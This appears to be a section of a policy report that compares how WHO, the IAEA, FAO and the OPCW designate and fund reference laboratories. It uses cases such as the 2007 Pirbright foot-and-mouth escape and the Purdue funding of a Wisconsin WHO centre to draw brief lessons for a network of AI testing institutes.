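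The two organisations share a network for foot-and-mouth disease, a very contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs and sheep. It dates from 2004 and links sixteen reference centres with affiliated laboratories in Asia and Africa. All the partners have signed an agreement to share data openly, and they meet every year to compare recent outbreaks. Donald King of the Pirbright Institute in England told the FAO conference that this helps them follow the virus between the seven regions where it persists. They had recently tracked one strain from South Asia into Southeast and East Asia, and others from East Africa to the Middle East, which no single national laboratory would receive enough samples to do.

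King's own institute shows that a good reference laboratory can also cause harm. On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease on a farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright. The virus closely matched a strain from Britain's 1967 epidemic that no longer circulated in animals but was being used in laboratories at Pirbright. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health, now the Pirbright Institute, shared the site with Merial, a private vaccine maker.

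The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the virus had probably escaped through old, leaking drains that carried waste from the laboratories to a treatment plant. Heavy rain that July had probably brought it to the surface, and lorries from building work on the site had probably carried contaminated mud past the farm. By the end of September the disease had reached eight farms. Britain restricted the movement of livestock, and other countries stopped importing British animals and meat. An official review later put the cost at about £150 million, and the farming industry bore most of it.

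The investigators could not establish whether the virus had come from the institute or from Merial, which handled much larger quantities. The organisations on the site had known that the drains needed work but had not agreed who should pay. The agriculture ministry licensed and inspected the site but was also a major customer of the institute, so it had reasons to keep the institute's work going. The government later moved inspections to the Health and Safety Executive.

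A proficiency test would not have prevented any of this, because the laboratory's diagnoses were not at fault. FAO now considers a laboratory's containment when it assesses applications, but it still relies on national regulators to inspect the buildings. Pirbright kept its international role and is still on the FAO list. Replacing it would have been difficult, since few laboratories had comparable expertise and virus collections. A designated AI institute could create a similar danger if thieves stole copies of unreleased models from it, or attack code written to test them. Whoever designated it would have to check its security as well as the accuracy of its tests.

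### Laboratories for chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 treaty banning these weapons, has some of the strictest rules for designating laboratories. A laboratory needs accreditation and at least two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. The organisers put small amounts of chemicals related to weapons, or to their breakdown products, into ordinary material such as soil or water, and the laboratory has about two weeks to identify them. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that is not there, because a false alarm in a real case could lead to an accusation of chemical warfare. Once designated, a laboratory has to take a test at least once a year. If its marks fall too low, the OPCW suspends it and sends it no real samples until its results improve. Real samples go to at least two designated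 laboratories, so the OPCW does not rely on a single laboratory, even one with excellent marks. However, many countries cannot afford a laboratory that meets these standards year after year.

### Two kinds of designation

WHO, the IAEA and FAO give titles to centres that they know and want to work with as partners. The IAEA's safeguards network and the OPCW instead require a laboratory to analyse known samples correctly before anyone relies on its results. The dosimetry laboratories are close to this second model, while the animal disease laboratories combine parts of both.

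| | Designation for partnership | Designation by proven measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | WHO and IAEA collaborating centres, FAO reference centres | IAEA safeguards laboratories, OPCW designated laboratories |
| Main grounds for selection | Reputation, relevance and earlier joint work | Correct results on test samples |
| Later checks | Annual reports and a review before renewal | Hidden control samples or regular proficiency tests |
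| Usual ways to lose the title or the work | Expiry, or notice from either side | Poor test results |
| Work it suits | Training, research, advice | Measurements that governments may dispute |
| Main weakness | Says little about accuracy | Few laboratories qualify, and tests do not cover security |

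## Who pays for the centres' work?

Host institutions pay for nearly all the work of centres designated by WHO, the IAEA or FAO. The three organisations provide the title and some of their own staff's time, and in return they get research, training and laboratory services they could not otherwise afford. This arrangement keeps the networks cheap, but it also affects which institutions can join and what they choose to work on.

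### The rules on money

WHO designation comes with no funding. Under WHO's staff manual, a centre pays for the agreed activities from its institution's core budget and raises any shortfall elsewhere. WHO can contribute to an activity in some cases, such as when the institution is in one of the least developed countries. WHO must have set the money aside beforehand, and the institution must contribute its own money or substantial support in kind. WHO may never be an activity's only funder or promise to cover its full cost.

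WHO can hire a collaborating centre under an ordinary contract, but only for work unrelated to the centre's terms of reference and workplan. If a laboratory's work as a centre is testing malaria drugs, WHO could pay it to run a nutrition survey but not to test more malaria drugs. This rule stops the contracts from becoming a hidden subsidy, but it also makes it hard for WHO to buy more of what a centre does best.

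WHO also limits where a centre can raise the rest of its funding. A centre should not take money from a company with a direct commercial interest in the result, so an insulin manufacturer should not support work on diabetes. If the interest is only indirect, WHO advises caution and prefers several competing funders to one. Companies should not pay the salaries of people working on the centre's activities. For normative work, a centre should generally accept no support from companies, foundations or other non-state bodies. These limits protect the work but rule out many of the most likely donors, since the companies most interested in a disease usually sell products for it.

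The IAEA's rule is similar, but a centre can ask for limited help in exceptional cases, and the IAEA reviews each request separately. Under FAO's standard terms, designation has no financial implications for FAO, and there is no exception for poorer institutions.

A centre's output can vary with its budget. Cefas, a British government laboratory for fisheries and marine science, is an FAO reference centre. Each year it agrees a programme that reflects FAO's mandate "and available funding", according to its *FAO Reference Centre work programmes and annual reports*.

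Institutions accept these terms mainly for the reputation. Doherty and colleagues write that the title brings recognition from national authorities and the public, makes international cooperation easier and sometimes helps attract money from other funders. But the directors whom Achab and Saraceno interviewed said that people usually came to work at a centre because of its research team, its subject or a pioneering scientist, not because of the WHO label.

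### What the work is worth

No reliable figure exists for the value of the centres' work. WHO's Director-General told the centres in a speech that they brought in "many millions of dollars" of in-kind contributions, but he did not give a total (WHO, 2025). The only known attempt to calculate one, by the Pan American Health Organization, covers a single region.

In the second half of 2019, PAHO sent all of its responsible officers a questionnaire about 187 centres and received answers for every centre. PAHO's *Identifying the most important deliverables* (2020) explains the method. The officers described what each centre had produced over the previous four years and estimated what PAHO would have had to pay for it, choosing one of nine price bands from under US$20,000 to over US$1 million. PAHO multiplied the middle value of each band by the number of centres in it and added up the results.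 A centre in the band from US$100,000 to US$199,999, for example, would have counted as about US$150,000.

The total was US$16,825,000 for 119 centres, or about US$141,000 per centre over the four years. That is about US$35,000 a year, probably less than it costs to employ one full-time scientist in a rich country.

The estimate has several weaknesses, and PAHO itself called it rough:

- **The prices are officials' guesses.** PAHO expected the whole questionnaire to take 10 to 15 minutes per centre, and it did not ask for invoices or staff hours. The officers also managed the centres they were pricing, so they may have valued them generously.
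- **The top band has no upper limit and so no middle value.** If PAHO counted each centre in it as US$1 million, it undervalued the largest contributors. The University of Miami's centre, for example, helps to offer a nursing leadership course with 90,330 enrolled participants. At only US$12 a head, that course alone would be worth more than US$1 million.
- **The total leaves out 68 centres.** Their officers did not feel confident enough to name a price. If these centres were worth as much on average as the others, the total would be about US$26 million. But they may have been unusual, for instance because they had done very little or because their work was hard to price.
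- **PAHO did not deduct its own spending.** It sometimes pays for travel and daily allowances when a centre's staff give training or advice. It recommended recording these costs in future.

The second and third weaknesses probably make the total too low, and the fourth makes it too high. The officers' guesses could have raised or lowered it.

The typical centre may also have given much less than the average of US$35,000 a year, because one centre that gave US$1 million would add as much to the total as a hundred that gave US$10,000 each. And PAHO asked what the work would have cost PAHO, which may differ from what the institution spent. A hospital might spend a great deal on a study for which PAHO would have paid very little.

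If each of the 800 or so centres worldwide gave US$35,000 a year, the network would contribute about US$28 million annually. This estimate is rough, because the centres in the Americas are not a representative sample and PAHO's survey mainly covered centres that PAHO staff had started.

The figure is an even weaker guide to the cost of testing AI models, because testing a leading model is closer to laboratory work than to a training course and also needs a lot of computing power. Training was the centres' most common activity, carried out by 77% of them, while only 13% did laboratory work and 5% responded to outbreaks. An Argentine institute for viral diseases, for example, sent experts to Bolivia in August 2019 to help laboratories diagnose an arenavirus infection, and later sent a second team to study which animals carried the virus.

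### What the directors say

Achab and Saraceno's interviews are the closest look at the shortage of money from the centres' side. Ten of the 13 directors named a lack of means to act, but that category covered information and regulations as well as resources, so some of the ten may have lacked information from WHO rather than money. Only three directors were recorded under a separate category for a lack of money and staff, and two of them were also among the ten.

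The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Even in a random sample, ten out of 13 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about half and nine tenths of all directors. The researchers instead began with directors who were easy to reach or whom they knew professionally, then used WHO's database to fill gaps. Almost three quarters of the 46 directors invited did not take part, and none of the 13 came from WHO's African Region, where money is probably tightest. Achab herself works at a collaborating centre, which may have helped the directors to speak openly but may also have influenced how she interpreted their answers.

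The interviews show that different kinds of centre make this complaint. The 13 directors worked in nine countries, from Switzerland to Morocco and Thailand, and on subjects from food safety to addiction. Five of the centres had held the title for 25 years or more. WHO's own evaluation, in which more than half of the centre heads surveyed named a lack of resources, is better evidence of how common the problem is.

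In the interviews, seven of the 12 directors who proposed ways to keep centres going wanted host institutions to provide resources for specific projects. Achab and Saraceno list ways to raise money, such as charging for some training and expert work or asking national health authorities for support. Another proposal is for WHO to bring companies into global projects under a charter that controls conflicts of interest.

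### What follows when the host pays

Only an institution with money to spare can become a centre, which favours rich institutions more than rich countries. Jakab and colleagues counted 57 centres in India in 2019 and 58 in Britain. India has so many because a large country can have many well-funded institutes even when its average income is low. Within rich countries, the designation often goes to elite universities, such as those in Britain's Russell Group and the Ivy League in the United States.

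In his closing remarks at WHO's first global forum for the centres, held in April 2026, the Director-General promised to make expansion in low- and middle-income countries a priority, including in states that have no centre (WHO, 2026). The centres had suggested pairing stronger institutions with weaker ones. He also offered to write letters supporting centres' grant applications, but he did not announce any WHO funding for new centres, so an institution that cannot pay for the work now will still have to find a funder.

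The second consequence is that centres tend to follow their own agendas. PAHO's staff reported that some centres wanted to pursue their own plans instead of the agreed workplan. Others included activities outside the agreement in their reports, and some expected PAHO to pay them. WHO's rules make this more likely. WHO accepts only work that an institution would not do anyway, yet expects the institution to pay for it. An institution short of money therefore has an obvious reason to offer WHO work it is already doing.

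Money is probably not the only reason centres depart from their workplans. PAHO's staff also said that a four-year workplan could become restrictive as priorities changed, so some centres may be responding to those changes. Some officers had no clear idea of what a workplan was supposed to achieve, because WHO's headquarters had not included them from the beginning.

An AI network on the same terms would run into both problems. The institutes able to join would mostly be those that governments already fund well, and each would have a reason to test what worried its own government. An institute might, for example, offer cyberattack tests it had already built for its national security agencies, while nobody paid to test how models behave in Swahili or Bengali.

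### Relying on the centres when money is short

WHO is turning to the centres more as its own income falls. In his 2025 speech the Director-General described sudden cuts in American funding and reductions in other countries' development aid, and asked the centres to strengthen their support. A year later he said WHO would rely on them "more than ever before". Doherty and colleagues also present the centres' in-kind support as a way for a smaller WHO to remain effective.

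This may work for a while, but the centres' money comes partly from the same governments. Many of the hosts are public universities, ministries and national institutes, so a government that cuts its payments to WHO may also cut the budgets of its own centres. Some shared work also depends on a few donors, as the loss of American money for shipping virus samples has shown. The network on drug-resistant infections has no budget of its own, so it has few other sources of money if its members' hosts stop paying.

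WHO has promised the centres more influence in return for their work. The Director-General said it would set up a joint committee with them, so that they would share in planning, and hold a second meeting in Geneva in April 2027. The centres had also asked for less paperwork. Such changes cost little and may keep some institutions interested, but they would not cover the cost of a laboratory.

### Charging the companies that benefit

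Influenza is the main example of a different approach. Laboratories around the world send flu viruses to WHO's surveillance network, and manufacturers use the network's viruses and data to make vaccines, tests and drugs. In 2011 the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which these manufacturers pay WHO a contribution. The contribution is US$28 million a year in cash, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. By coincidence, that is about the same as the rough estimate above for the work of all the collaborating centres.

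To identify the payers, WHO sends a questionnaire every year to companies that already contribute, companies and institutions doing research on influenza, and everyone recorded as having received the relevant virus material. WHO then sets each manufacturer's share according to its nature and capacities, so a large vaccine maker should pay more than a small maker of test kits.

The money pays for pandemic preparedness, pandemic response and the secretariat that runs the framework. A group of independent experts meets every two years to review the projects proposed for funding. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that US$350 million was collected and 86 countries were supported. Fifteen full years at the current rate would have brought in US$420 million, so the companies did not pay the full amount every year.

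Companies can also contribute in kind. WHO has signed more than 100 agreements with recipients of virus material and expects to receive about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. It has also secured 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to five million courses of antiviral treatment.

Manufacturers pay WHO, which decides how to spend the money after outside experts have reviewed the projects, so no company chooses a laboratory or pays it for a particular result. But the money is meant for influenza, so it does not help centres that work on mental health or food safety. Most of it goes to building countries' capacity, and it is not a fund for salaries at the designated centres.

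Vaccine makers need the latest viruses from WHO, since without them they could end up making the wrong vaccine. AI testers, by contrast, need the developers' models, so a similar charge on AI developers would probably have to be required by law or made a condition of selling models in a large market.

### Selling a product

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden funds itself. It is a WHO collaborating centre that runs WHO's international programme for monitoring the side effects of medicines. WHO and the Swedish government founded it in 1978, and each appoints three members of its board. According to UMC's *Scientifically and financially independent*, the centre sells products and services for monitoring drug safety, and its only other outside funding is grants for specific projects.

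Its best-known product is WHODrug Global, a dictionary of standard names and codes for medicines. Doctors in different countries may report side effects of the same drug under different brand names, and the dictionary lets analysts match those reports. Drug companies also use it to record which medicines clinical trial participants are taking. WHO's *Uppsala Reports*, a page about the centre's magazine, identifies the WHODrug products as the centre's most notable source of income.

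UMC is much larger than a typical centre. Funnelfeedr's *WHO Collaborating Centre for Int Drug Monitoring*, an entry in a commercial company database, lists 200 to 499 employees and a yearly turnover of between 500 million and 1 billion Swedish kronor (very roughly US$50 million to US$100 million). The turnover range is wide and does not come from the centre's published accounts, so it only indicates the rough scale. If it is right, UMC takes in more in one year than PAHO's estimate for 119 centres over four years.

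WHO and UMC both say that this way of funding protects the centre's independence. It does mean that no ministry can threaten the centre's budget in a bad year, and that the centre can withstand losing one of its many customers. But it still depends on its customers as a group, and some of them make the medicines whose side effects it monitors. One safeguard is that no company has the right to appoint members of the centre's board.

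Few centres could copy UMC's funding model, because UMC has a product that companies constantly need and that becomes more useful as more of them adopt it. An FAO centre would also have to work around its terms, which forbid commercial use of the results of its work for FAO.

Licensing would work less well for an AI safety institute's tests than for a drug dictionary, which stays useful however closely a company studies it. If a developer bought a set of test questions and trained its model on them, the model's score would no longer show much about its abilities. The institute could safely sell software for running tests, or charge for training other governments' staff, but it would have to keep its most sensitive questions to itself and would need other funding to write them.

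## How have companies and governments influenced designated centres?

For about a decade, a research group at the University of Wisconsin took money from companies that sold opioid painkillers while helping WHO write guidance on access to those drugs. This is one of the best-documented cases of company funding at a designated centre, though people still disagree about how much it affected WHO's advice. Governments often influence centres more directly, because they own many of them and can give them orders.

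### The Wisconsin pain group

Opioids such as morphine relieve severe pain, but they can cause dependence and fatal overdoses. In many countries, laws meant to prevent addiction also make it hard for doctors to get morphine for dying patients. In *Ensuring balance in national policies on controlled substances* (2011), WHO estimated that 5.5 million people with terminal cancer had untreated moderate or severe pain each year. The Wisconsin centre, the Pain & Policy Studies Group, worked to change such laws.

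In the late 1990s, the group began to develop guidelines that governments could use to check their drug laws. According to *Ensuring Patient Access to Essential Medicines While Minimizing Harmful Use* (Gilson, Maurer and colleagues, 2011), the group's members analysed the international drug treaties and brought experts to Wisconsin in 1999 to finish the text. WHO published it in 2000. The paper's six authors all belonged to the group, but WHO also acknowledges that the centre developed the original version.

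Purdue Pharma, an American company, launched its opioid OxyContin in 1996. It made US$45 million from the drug that year and US$1.5 billion in 2002, according to *Corrupting Influences* (2019), a report by two members of the US Congress.

The group's links with Purdue came to light through university records that the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel obtained under an open records law. Using these records, Fauber (2011) reported in *Academics Profit By Making the Case for Opioid Painkillers* that opioid makers had given the group about US$2.5 million over roughly a decade, including about US$1.6 million from Purdue. Fauber wrote that Purdue's payments began in 2000, but the Journal Sentinel's follow-up article, *UW group ends drug firm funds* (2011), gave the date as 1999. The difference matters because the group was finishing its first guideline for WHO at about that time, and payments that began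 in 2000 may have come too late to affect it.

A university official later confirmed the Purdue figure to Kittle (2019), whose *Who Pays For The Pain?* reported that it made up about 20% of the group's funding. This implies that the group's budget for the period was about US$8 million and that opioid makers together provided roughly 30% of it. Purdue alone gave about US$150,000 a year, around four times what PAHO estimated an average centre's work was worth to PAHO.

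During these years, the group publicly opposed tighter control of opioids. In 2006, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) linked deaths from prescription opioids to a steep rise in prescribing. Two of the group's officials criticised the paper in the same journal and warned against more regulation, without disclosing the money from opioid makers. In 2007, Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to charges over misleading claims that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers. The fines and restitution came to US$635 million. The group continued to take Purdue's money until 2010.

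In early 2010, Willem Scholten, who led WHO's work on access to these medicines, invited the group to help revise the 2000 guideline. In September, WHO renewed the group's designation. The dean of the medical school later said that the group had decided to meet WHO's new conflict of interest standards and would no longer accept money from companies that sold opioids. Existing contracts continued until they expired.

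In November 2010, the group's director, James Cleary, served as a temporary adviser to WHO at the Geneva meeting where experts discussed the final draft. WHO published the guidance in March 2011 with a summary of participants' declared interests. Cleary's entry includes a yearly fee from one drug company, payments from two others to his university for studies, and fees for talks. It names him as the group's director but does not mention Purdue's grants to the group. Another participant, a German researcher, declared that opioid makers had funded colleagues in her unit. At least one person had therefore understood that WHO might want to know about funding for an institution as well as payments to the individual.

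The most controversial passage in WHO's guidance said there was "no need to fear accidental death or dependence" if doctors prescribed opioids at established doses. Retraction Watch's *WHO formally retracts opioid guidelines that came under fire* (2020) quotes the passage in full and contrasts it with roughly 50,000 American opioid deaths in 2017. Those deaths included many from illegal drugs, so the figure does not show whether WHO was right about careful prescribing. But WHO itself wrote in 2019 that even patients who take opioids as directed run some risk of dependence, overdose and accidental death.

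Fauber's article appeared within weeks of the guidance. Two days later Andrew Kolodny, a psychiatrist who campaigned against careless opioid prescribing, asked WHO to end its relationship with the group. Cecilia Sepúlveda, a WHO doctor who had contributed to the guidance, replied that WHO was looking into the matter, according to the Journal Sentinel. WHO left the guidance in place for another eight years.

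### How WHO came to withdraw its guidance

In May 2019, two members of the US House of Representatives, the Democrat Katherine Clark and the Republican Hal Rogers, published *Corrupting Influences*, which accused Purdue of influencing the 2011 guidance and a 2012 WHO guideline on children's pain. They focused mainly on pain societies and experts who had ties to opioid makers and had advised WHO or helped to pay for its work. They cited the Wisconsin centre as a reason to think Purdue's involvement had begun before 2007.

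The lawmakers also compared WHO's advice with Purdue's marketing plans. WHO had long advised doctors to treat pain in three steps: a painkiller that is not an opioid, then a mild opioid such as codeine, then a strong one such as morphine. The Washington Post's *Congressional report* (2019) describes a Purdue plan from 1996 to make OxyContin the preferred drug for the second step and then keep patients on it. In 2012, WHO dropped the middle step for children, so doctors would go straight from a drug like ibuprofen to a strong opioid. This change suited a company that sold strong opioids, but WHO said it made the change because strong opioids helped children more than milder ones did.

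Purdue strongly denied the claims and told NBC News that it had no operations outside the United States (*U.N. agency is accused of helping Purdue Pharma spread opioid epidemic*, 2019). This was a narrow defence, because the family that controlled Purdue also owned Mundipharma, a network of companies that sold opioids abroad. WHO disputed one of the lawmakers' complaints, that it had never answered their 2017 letter. A spokesman told NBC News that the Director-General at the time had replied that May.

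WHO withdrew both documents in June 2019 and has published two versions of its reasons. Its *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) cited concerns about "perceived conflicts of interest declared by certain experts" and acknowledged that some of the advice did not reflect current evidence. *Retraction of WHO guidance on opioid use* (2020), published in WHO's own journal, put new scientific evidence first and added that the withdrawal would also deal with any conflicts of interest. Neither version mentions Purdue or the Wisconsin centre, and WHO did not accept that a company had influenced its advice.

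Doctors disagreed about the decision. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety expert at Johns Hopkins University who had testified against opioid makers in court, told Retraction Watch that the documents contained "grossly inaccurate scientific claims" and that WHO was right to retract them. Palliative care organisations objected in a *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019). They denied any commercial influence and complained that the lawmakers' staff had not contacted anyone named in the report. These organisations had a stake in the dispute, since the lawmakers had criticised some of them. The World Medical Association (2019), which represents doctors' associations around the world, had less of a stake. It complained that WHO had not consulted the medical profession and had left doctors without support in countries that had no laws on the subject,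 and it reaffirmed that view in 2024.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The university has consistently denied that the group promoted inappropriate prescribing. Its spokeswoman told Kittle that Purdue's money was an unrestricted grant, that the group did no work for the company, and that the group held the same position before and after taking the money. The group described that position as "balance", meaning that patients should get the painkillers they need while governments prevent misuse.

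There is some support for the last point. In 1996, several years before the first known payment from Purdue, the group's founder, David Joranson, co-wrote a statement by two American pain societies that opioids were safe and effective for long-term pain not caused by cancer, and that the risk of addiction was low. But a company can also gain from a grant by paying people who already agree with it to write more papers, hold more meetings and advise more governments.

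The records show the payments, the group's failure to disclose them in several papers, its authorship of the 2000 guideline and its director's part in the revision. There is no proof in them that Purdue asked for particular wording or saw the drafts. It is also unclear how much of the disputed text came from Wisconsin. WHO's list of the people who prepared the 2011 update includes WHO staff and researchers in Germany and Britain, but nobody from the group.

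The lawmakers inferred Purdue's influence from its payments and from the resemblance between its marketing and WHO's advice. They were more cautious in places than the headlines suggested. In the press release *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma’s corrupting influence* (Office of Katherine Clark, 2019), they wrote that it "appears" Purdue had got its marketing strategies into WHO's work through organisations it funded. This is plausible, but doctors worried about untreated pain could have reached similar conclusions without Purdue's help, and in the 1990s many did.

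Some critics have gone well beyond the evidence. A former insurance executive told Kittle that Wisconsin had twice the opioid death rate of neighbouring Iowa and Minnesota because the university took Purdue's money. Wisconsin's 2016 rate, 15.8 deaths per 100,000 people, was more than twice that of either state. But it was not far above the national rate of 13.3, and comparing three states cannot isolate the effect of one research group.

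### WHO's rules on company money

WHO's current rules for its centres are stricter than the practice at Wisconsin was. They follow a framework for dealing with companies and other non-state bodies that the World Health Assembly adopted in 2016. The rules bar centres from taking money from companies with a direct commercial interest in the work and, generally, from accepting support from any non-state body for normative work. A centre also should not use employees on loan from a company with even an indirect interest in the work, and it cannot include company-commissioned research in its workplan.

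For some industries, WHO extends its funding ban to the whole institution that hosts a collaborating centre. A university with such a centre should not take money from tobacco or arms companies, even for a department that has nothing to do with WHO.

The rules also cover gifts without a stated purpose, which is how the university describes Purdue's grants. A centre may not spend such a gift on work in which the donor has a direct commercial interest, and the gift must not be so large that the centre comes to depend on it. The centre keeps full control over what it publishes and when. It must acknowledge the donor publicly and get a written promise that the donor will not use the results for advertising.

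WHO learns about a centre's interests mainly from the institution. The head of the proposed centre must find out whether companies fund the work or pay any of the staff, and report any such funding or payments on the designation form. The institution then attests that its staff have declared their interests and that it has dealt with any conflicts. It collects these declarations in its own way, and WHO does not want it to use the form for WHO's own experts.

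WHO assesses the risk based on what the institution has told it. It can remove an activity from the workplan, exclude a staff member from the activity, or require the centre to publish the conflict. If the two sides cannot agree on a solution, WHO refuses the designation.

### Would the rules have stopped the Wisconsin case?

Under today's rules, Purdue could not openly have paid for the 2000 guideline, because the text was normative work and the company sold the drugs in question. A strict reading would also have barred most of the company's unrestricted grants, since nearly everything the group did concerned opioids. But the group could have kept a separate account and argued that Purdue's money paid only for its work on American state laws, which fell outside its agreement with WHO. The people writing for WHO would still have worked in a group that got a fifth of its income from Purdue.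 WHO sets no percentage at which a centre counts as dependent on a donor, so an official would have had to decide whether a fifth was too much.

The rules also work only if the institution reports the money. That seems to have happened in 2010, because the group certified to WHO that it would not accept funds from companies with a commercial interest in opioids. WHO's standards did therefore cut off the payments, but only about ten years after the payments began and three years after Purdue's guilty plea. The certificate also did not cover everything. In April 2011, the group could not say whether its staff had personally stopped taking money from opioid makers, because staff had until the end of the month to file their disclosure forms with the university.

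Disclosure also has limits, because better forms do not help if nobody acts on the answers. WHO said in 2019 that experts had declared some of the interests that caused concern, but it had published the guidance anyway. It could have kept those experts out of the discussion in Geneva or sent the draft to reviewers with no links to opioid makers.

The rules for centres have two other gaps. First, they apply to the money a centre takes, and WHO does not require its staff to re-examine texts that a centre wrote with funding it has since given up. WHO was already building on the 2000 guideline when the group gave up its company funding in 2010. Second, the rules do not cover pain societies, one of which helped pay for the 2011 guidance. WHO has to deal with such bodies under its wider framework. Today's rules would probably have ended Purdue's payments sooner if the group had reported them, but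 they would not have addressed most of the lawmakers' complaints.

It is also hard to know how many similar cases there are. The Journal Sentinel found this one because Wisconsin law gives the public access to state universities' records. Many centres belong to private universities or are in countries without such a law, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

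AI safety institutes could not simply copy WHO's rules, because WHO counts gifts in kind as support. A developer that gives an institute early access to its model is giving something valuable to the people who will judge its product, but they cannot do the test without it. A workable rule would have to allow access to the model but forbid the developer from providing money, staff or free computing power, which can come from other sources.

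### The United States leaves WHO

A government can cut a centre that it owns off from its international partners, as happened in WHO's influenza network. Laboratories in more than 130 countries collect flu samples, and seven collaborating centres analyse them and help to choose the strains for vaccines. One of the seven is at the CDC. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. Within days the CDC told its staff to stop working with WHO, and American influenza data stopped reaching the organisation.

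The loss of American money also affected the other centres. WHO pays for shipping virus samples, and the United States had been its biggest funder. According to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026), the number of shipments fell in 2025. Wealthier countries then began to pay for their own shipments so that WHO could spend its remaining money on samples from poorer countries. By February 2026, according to a WHO official, the centres and other laboratories had ended up sharing more viruses than before.

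The US withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The next month, about 50 flu scientists met in Istanbul to choose the vaccine strains for the coming season. Until shortly before the meeting, it was unclear whether the CDC would take part. The US government then allowed its scientists to join by video, but only to provide technical expertise, share surveillance data and contribute to scientific discussion, and said that its decision to leave WHO stood. NPR still counted the CDC among the seven centres, so the CDC had apparently kept its role after the US gave up membership. That might not be possible at the IAEA, which designates only institutions in its member states.

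The network therefore coped with a sudden loss of money, but it has not yet had to cope with losing a major centre, because the CDC resumed taking part. Seven laboratories can probably cover for one another for a while. The same order would do more damage to a network in which only one or two institutes could test the most capable AI models. Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's work on such diseases until 2025, warned that the recovery in samples did not mean a return to normal, because WHO was still short of funds.

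Jernigan also expected the United States to lose influence. He argued that the choice of strains depends partly on conversations between researchers in the room, and that scientists from other countries would have less reason to favour viruses common in America. There is no sign of this so far. The vaccine recommended at the meeting covers the variant behind the latest wave of infections, in the United States and elsewhere, and includes a virus from Pennsylvania that the CDC had analysed. But this was only one meeting, and the scientists would probably have chosen that variant anyway because it had spread around the world.

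Governments can also put pressure on centres by withholding what they need. In 2007 Indonesia, which then had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples to WHO's centres. Its government objected that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to the 2011 framework under which influenza manufacturers pay WHO. Indonesia's protest helped to win a fairer arrangement, but in the meantime the centres had fewer samples of a dangerous virus to study.

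### When the state owns the laboratory

Many of the IAEA's and FAO's centres belong to governments that want the relevant industry to do well. The Philippine Nuclear Research Institute, which the IAEA designated for its work on harmful algae, is legally required to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology. For decades, it also licensed and inspected users of radioactive materials. The IAEA has a similar duty to promote nuclear technology under its own statute, so it has little reason to regard a centre's enthusiasm for it as a conflict of interest.

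An institute's interests matter less when it takes measurements than when it gives advice. An institute that favours nuclear technology can still measure algal toxins correctly, and the IAEA includes control samples among the inspection swipes it sends to national laboratories. Advice is harder to check. If a state nuclear agency helps the IAEA train officials from a country considering its first reactor, a control sample cannot show whether the agency has played down the costs.

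There is little public evidence on whether governments have influenced IAEA collaborating centres. No government is widely known to have dictated a centre's findings, but outsiders would have trouble finding such a case because the IAEA does not publish its assessments of the centres.

Agriculture offers better evidence, because disease in farm animals can quickly close export markets. In late 1986, scientists at Britain's Central Veterinary Laboratory in Weybridge identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). The laboratory belonged to the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both animal health and farmers' interests. A public inquiry reported in 2000 that officials had restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987, mainly because they feared the effect on exports and the political consequences. Vets outside the government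 therefore had less chance to recognise and report further cases. The scientists published their description of the disease in October 1987.

The Weybridge laboratory now belongs to the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency, which FAO has designated as a reference centre. Nothing suggests that the scientists got the diagnosis wrong, but the ministry controlled when other people heard about it, and a proficiency test cannot detect that. Twenty years later, when foot-and-mouth disease reached the farm near Pirbright, officials announced it at once, despite the cost to exports. That disease spreads so fast that secrecy would have been dangerous and hard to maintain. A government might find it easier to withhold an unfavourable test of an AI model, especially if only its own institute had examined the model.

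## When do the centres' findings become international standards?

A centre's finding becomes a standard only when somebody else adopts it, because designated centres have no authority over governments or companies. Most of what the centres produce is never adopted. The strongest exception is the influenza vaccine. WHO's collaborating centres advise on its ingredients twice a year, and regulators and manufacturers in many countries usually follow their advice within weeks.

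### From a patient's sample to a vaccine

Flu viruses keep changing their surface proteins, so antibodies from an old vaccine may not recognise a new virus. WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, dating from 1952, tracks these changes. Its laboratories test 50,000 to 150,000 samples a week, according to Kondor (2026), in *Global Influenza Virus Surveillance and Characterization*, a presentation to American vaccine advisers. Kondor represents the Atlanta collaborating centre at WHO's meetings.

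National laboratories find out which type of flu each patient has and choose which viruses to send to a collaborating centre. WHO asks them for viruses from a range of places, dates and patient ages, along with viruses that resist drugs or that the laboratory cannot identify. There are collaborating centres in Australia, Britain, China, Japan and Russia, and two in the United States. In April 2026, WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) listed three more, in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong, that WHO had just designated or was about to designate.

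To find out whether a vaccine still matches circulating viruses, a centre takes a ferret that has never had flu, infects it with the vaccine strain and collects antibodies from its blood. Flu viruses make red blood cells clump together, and antibodies that recognise a virus prevent this. The laboratory dilutes the antibodies step by step to find the weakest solution that still prevents clumping. In one of the Melbourne centre's comparisons, antibodies against a Croatian virus, a model for the 2025–26 vaccine, still worked against that virus when diluted 320 times. They worked against a newer virus from Darwin only when diluted 40 times or less. The centres count an eightfold drop as a poor match.

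The centres also sequence the genes of some viruses and test blood from vaccinated people. They compare results by teleconference six weeks and two weeks before each WHO meeting (Ampofo, Baylor and colleagues, *Improving influenza vaccine virus selection*, 2011). WHO sends a summary of each call to the manufacturers, who can start preparing for a likely change.

### Who decides on the strains

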